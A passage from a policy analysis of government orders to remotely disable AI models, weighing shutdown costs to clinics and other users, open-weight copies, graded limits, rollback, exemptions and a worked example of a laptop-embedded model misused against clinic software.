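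Anthropic has reportedly given lawmakers its own draft bill, which would limit government action to imminent, catastrophic risks such as cyberattacks or biological weapons. Critics quoted in Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) said this would let technology companies decide how many deaths are acceptable. Anthropic has an interest in narrowing a power the government has already used against it. Still, any emergency law needs some threshold, and Lieu and Moran's bill also sets one of 10 deaths for one type of incident.

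States may also be able to order models disabled. The three rival bills in Congress would all leave stronger state laws in place, and Lieu has said he would reject a bill that prevents states from exceeding federal standards. California could then still issue an order against a model that the federal government had cleared. A company can usually determine its users' locations more easily than their nationalities, so a state order might affect only users in California. But an order to stop a model that was attacking other computers would have to apply everywhere to be effective.

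Defenders of open weights can also cite the events of June. A law firm running a downloaded model on its own server that week would have been unaffected, regardless of who was right about the jailbreak. Neither a mistaken or vindictive order nor a supplier's change of mind could have disabled its copy. Rasser, who is not arguing for open models, says that unpredictable shutdowns push customers towards cheaper Chinese models that are easy to deploy.

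The same protection extends to a criminal with the same file. It helps people who can't afford the hardware least, because they would still depend on hosted services. But it does limit state power, and requiring a government shutoff in every model would remove that limit. For a large open-weight model, officials have the most influence before release. A review at that stage, with a deadline, published reasons and a right to challenge the result, fits these models better than an emergency order that will miss most copies. Without the deadline, officials could delay a release indefinitely, and the review could become censorship.

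### When every copy stops at once

Some people depend on a model in ways that neither the developer nor the government can see. A fully effective shutdown would cut them all off at once.

Suppose 1,000 clinics use the same model to sort urgent messages from patients, and each clinic's copy fails on one random day a year. On an average day about three clinics are without it, and they can borrow staff or send patients to a neighbour. An order that disables every copy for one day causes the same loss of 1,000 clinic-days, but no neighbour has a working copy, and every clinic tries to hire the same temporary staff. An 18-day order would cause a loss of 18,000 clinic-days. That might be justified if the model had a fault that endangered patients. If the concern was that a few people elsewhere could use it to write malicious software, the clinics would lose the model because of a danger they had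 nothing to do with.

Graded limits are best when the hazard is confined to one kind of request. Rasser suggests a patch and closer monitoring for a narrow jailbreak, restricted access for a moderate risk of misuse, and an emergency order only for an acute threat to national security. A clinic that uses a model to sort messages does not need it to write software that breaks into computers, so the developer could block that ability without disrupting the clinic's work. On the first day, however, engineers may not know whether such a block will hold, and briefly disabling the whole model can be justified while they find out.

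If a fault is new to the latest version of a model, the developer can move users back to an earlier one, such as last month's. The AI Kill Switch Act lists this among the measures to consider. On a customer's own machine, rollback protection would normally block the older version, so the developer has to test it in advance, sign it as an approved replacement and store it on the machine. Moving users back does not stop a jailbreak that also works on the older version.

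Exemptions let hospitals or power companies keep the full model while everyone else loses it. They are easy to justify but hard to run, because the developer must know who these users are before the emergency, and each exempt copy still works and becomes more attractive to steal. An exemption should therefore come with conditions, such as requiring a hospital to log its requests and keep the model off the public internet. It should also have an end date, or exempt users will have little reason to move to a safer model.

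A business can also prepare for a shutdown by keeping a tested model from a second supplier, which it can switch to within hours, though perhaps with worse results. Keeping the backup on its own hardware would protect the business from an order against either supplier. Backups cost money and staff time, and many small firms won't keep one, so a government that wants the power to shut models down should plan for customers without one.

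### Applying the test to a local model

The six questions for judging a remote disablement have different answers for different copies of the same model. Suppose a model built into 5 million office laptops turns out to help untrained people break into a common brand of clinic software. The laptop maker refuses to act, and a government agency is considering an order to disable the model. The model's developer has also published the weights for anyone to download.

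| Question | Copies built into laptops | Downloaded copies |
|---|---|---|
| Who is endangered? | Patients of the clinics, if the model stays on; people who rely on it at work, if it stops | The same patients; stopping honest users protects few of them |
| Would less do? | Block requests about breaking into software, and fix the clinics' software | Fix the clinics' software, and ask hosts to stop serving the model |
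| Who decides? | The agency, once somebody independent of the maker and its rivals has confirmed the claim | The agency can order hosts and websites to act, but no one can order the file to stop |
| What notice? | Hours for a block on one ability; days for a full shutdown | A public warning, timed so that it doesn't direct attackers to the file |
| What remedy? | A safe replacement model, or money if the maker advertised the feature | A corrected version to download |
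| Appeal or reversal? | Owners as well as the maker should be able to object, and an update should restore the feature | Hosts should be able to challenge the order in court |

The agency should count the attackers an order would stop, because the number of copies disabled can be misleading. Suppose 100 people want to misuse the model, and 80 of them would download the public file as soon as the copies on their laptops stopped working. Disabling all 5 million copies would then stop 20 attackers and take the model from almost 5 million people who had done nothing wrong. Blocking the one ability would stop the same 20 and leave other users nearly everything else the model can do. Fixing the clinics' software would protect the patients from all 100.

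A full shutdown of the laptops' copies would make more sense if the developer had never published the weights, because attackers would then have no obvious other way to get the model. Even so, the agency should set the order to expire once most clinics had installed the fix, and should publish a weekly count of those that had, so that owners would know how long they would be without the model.
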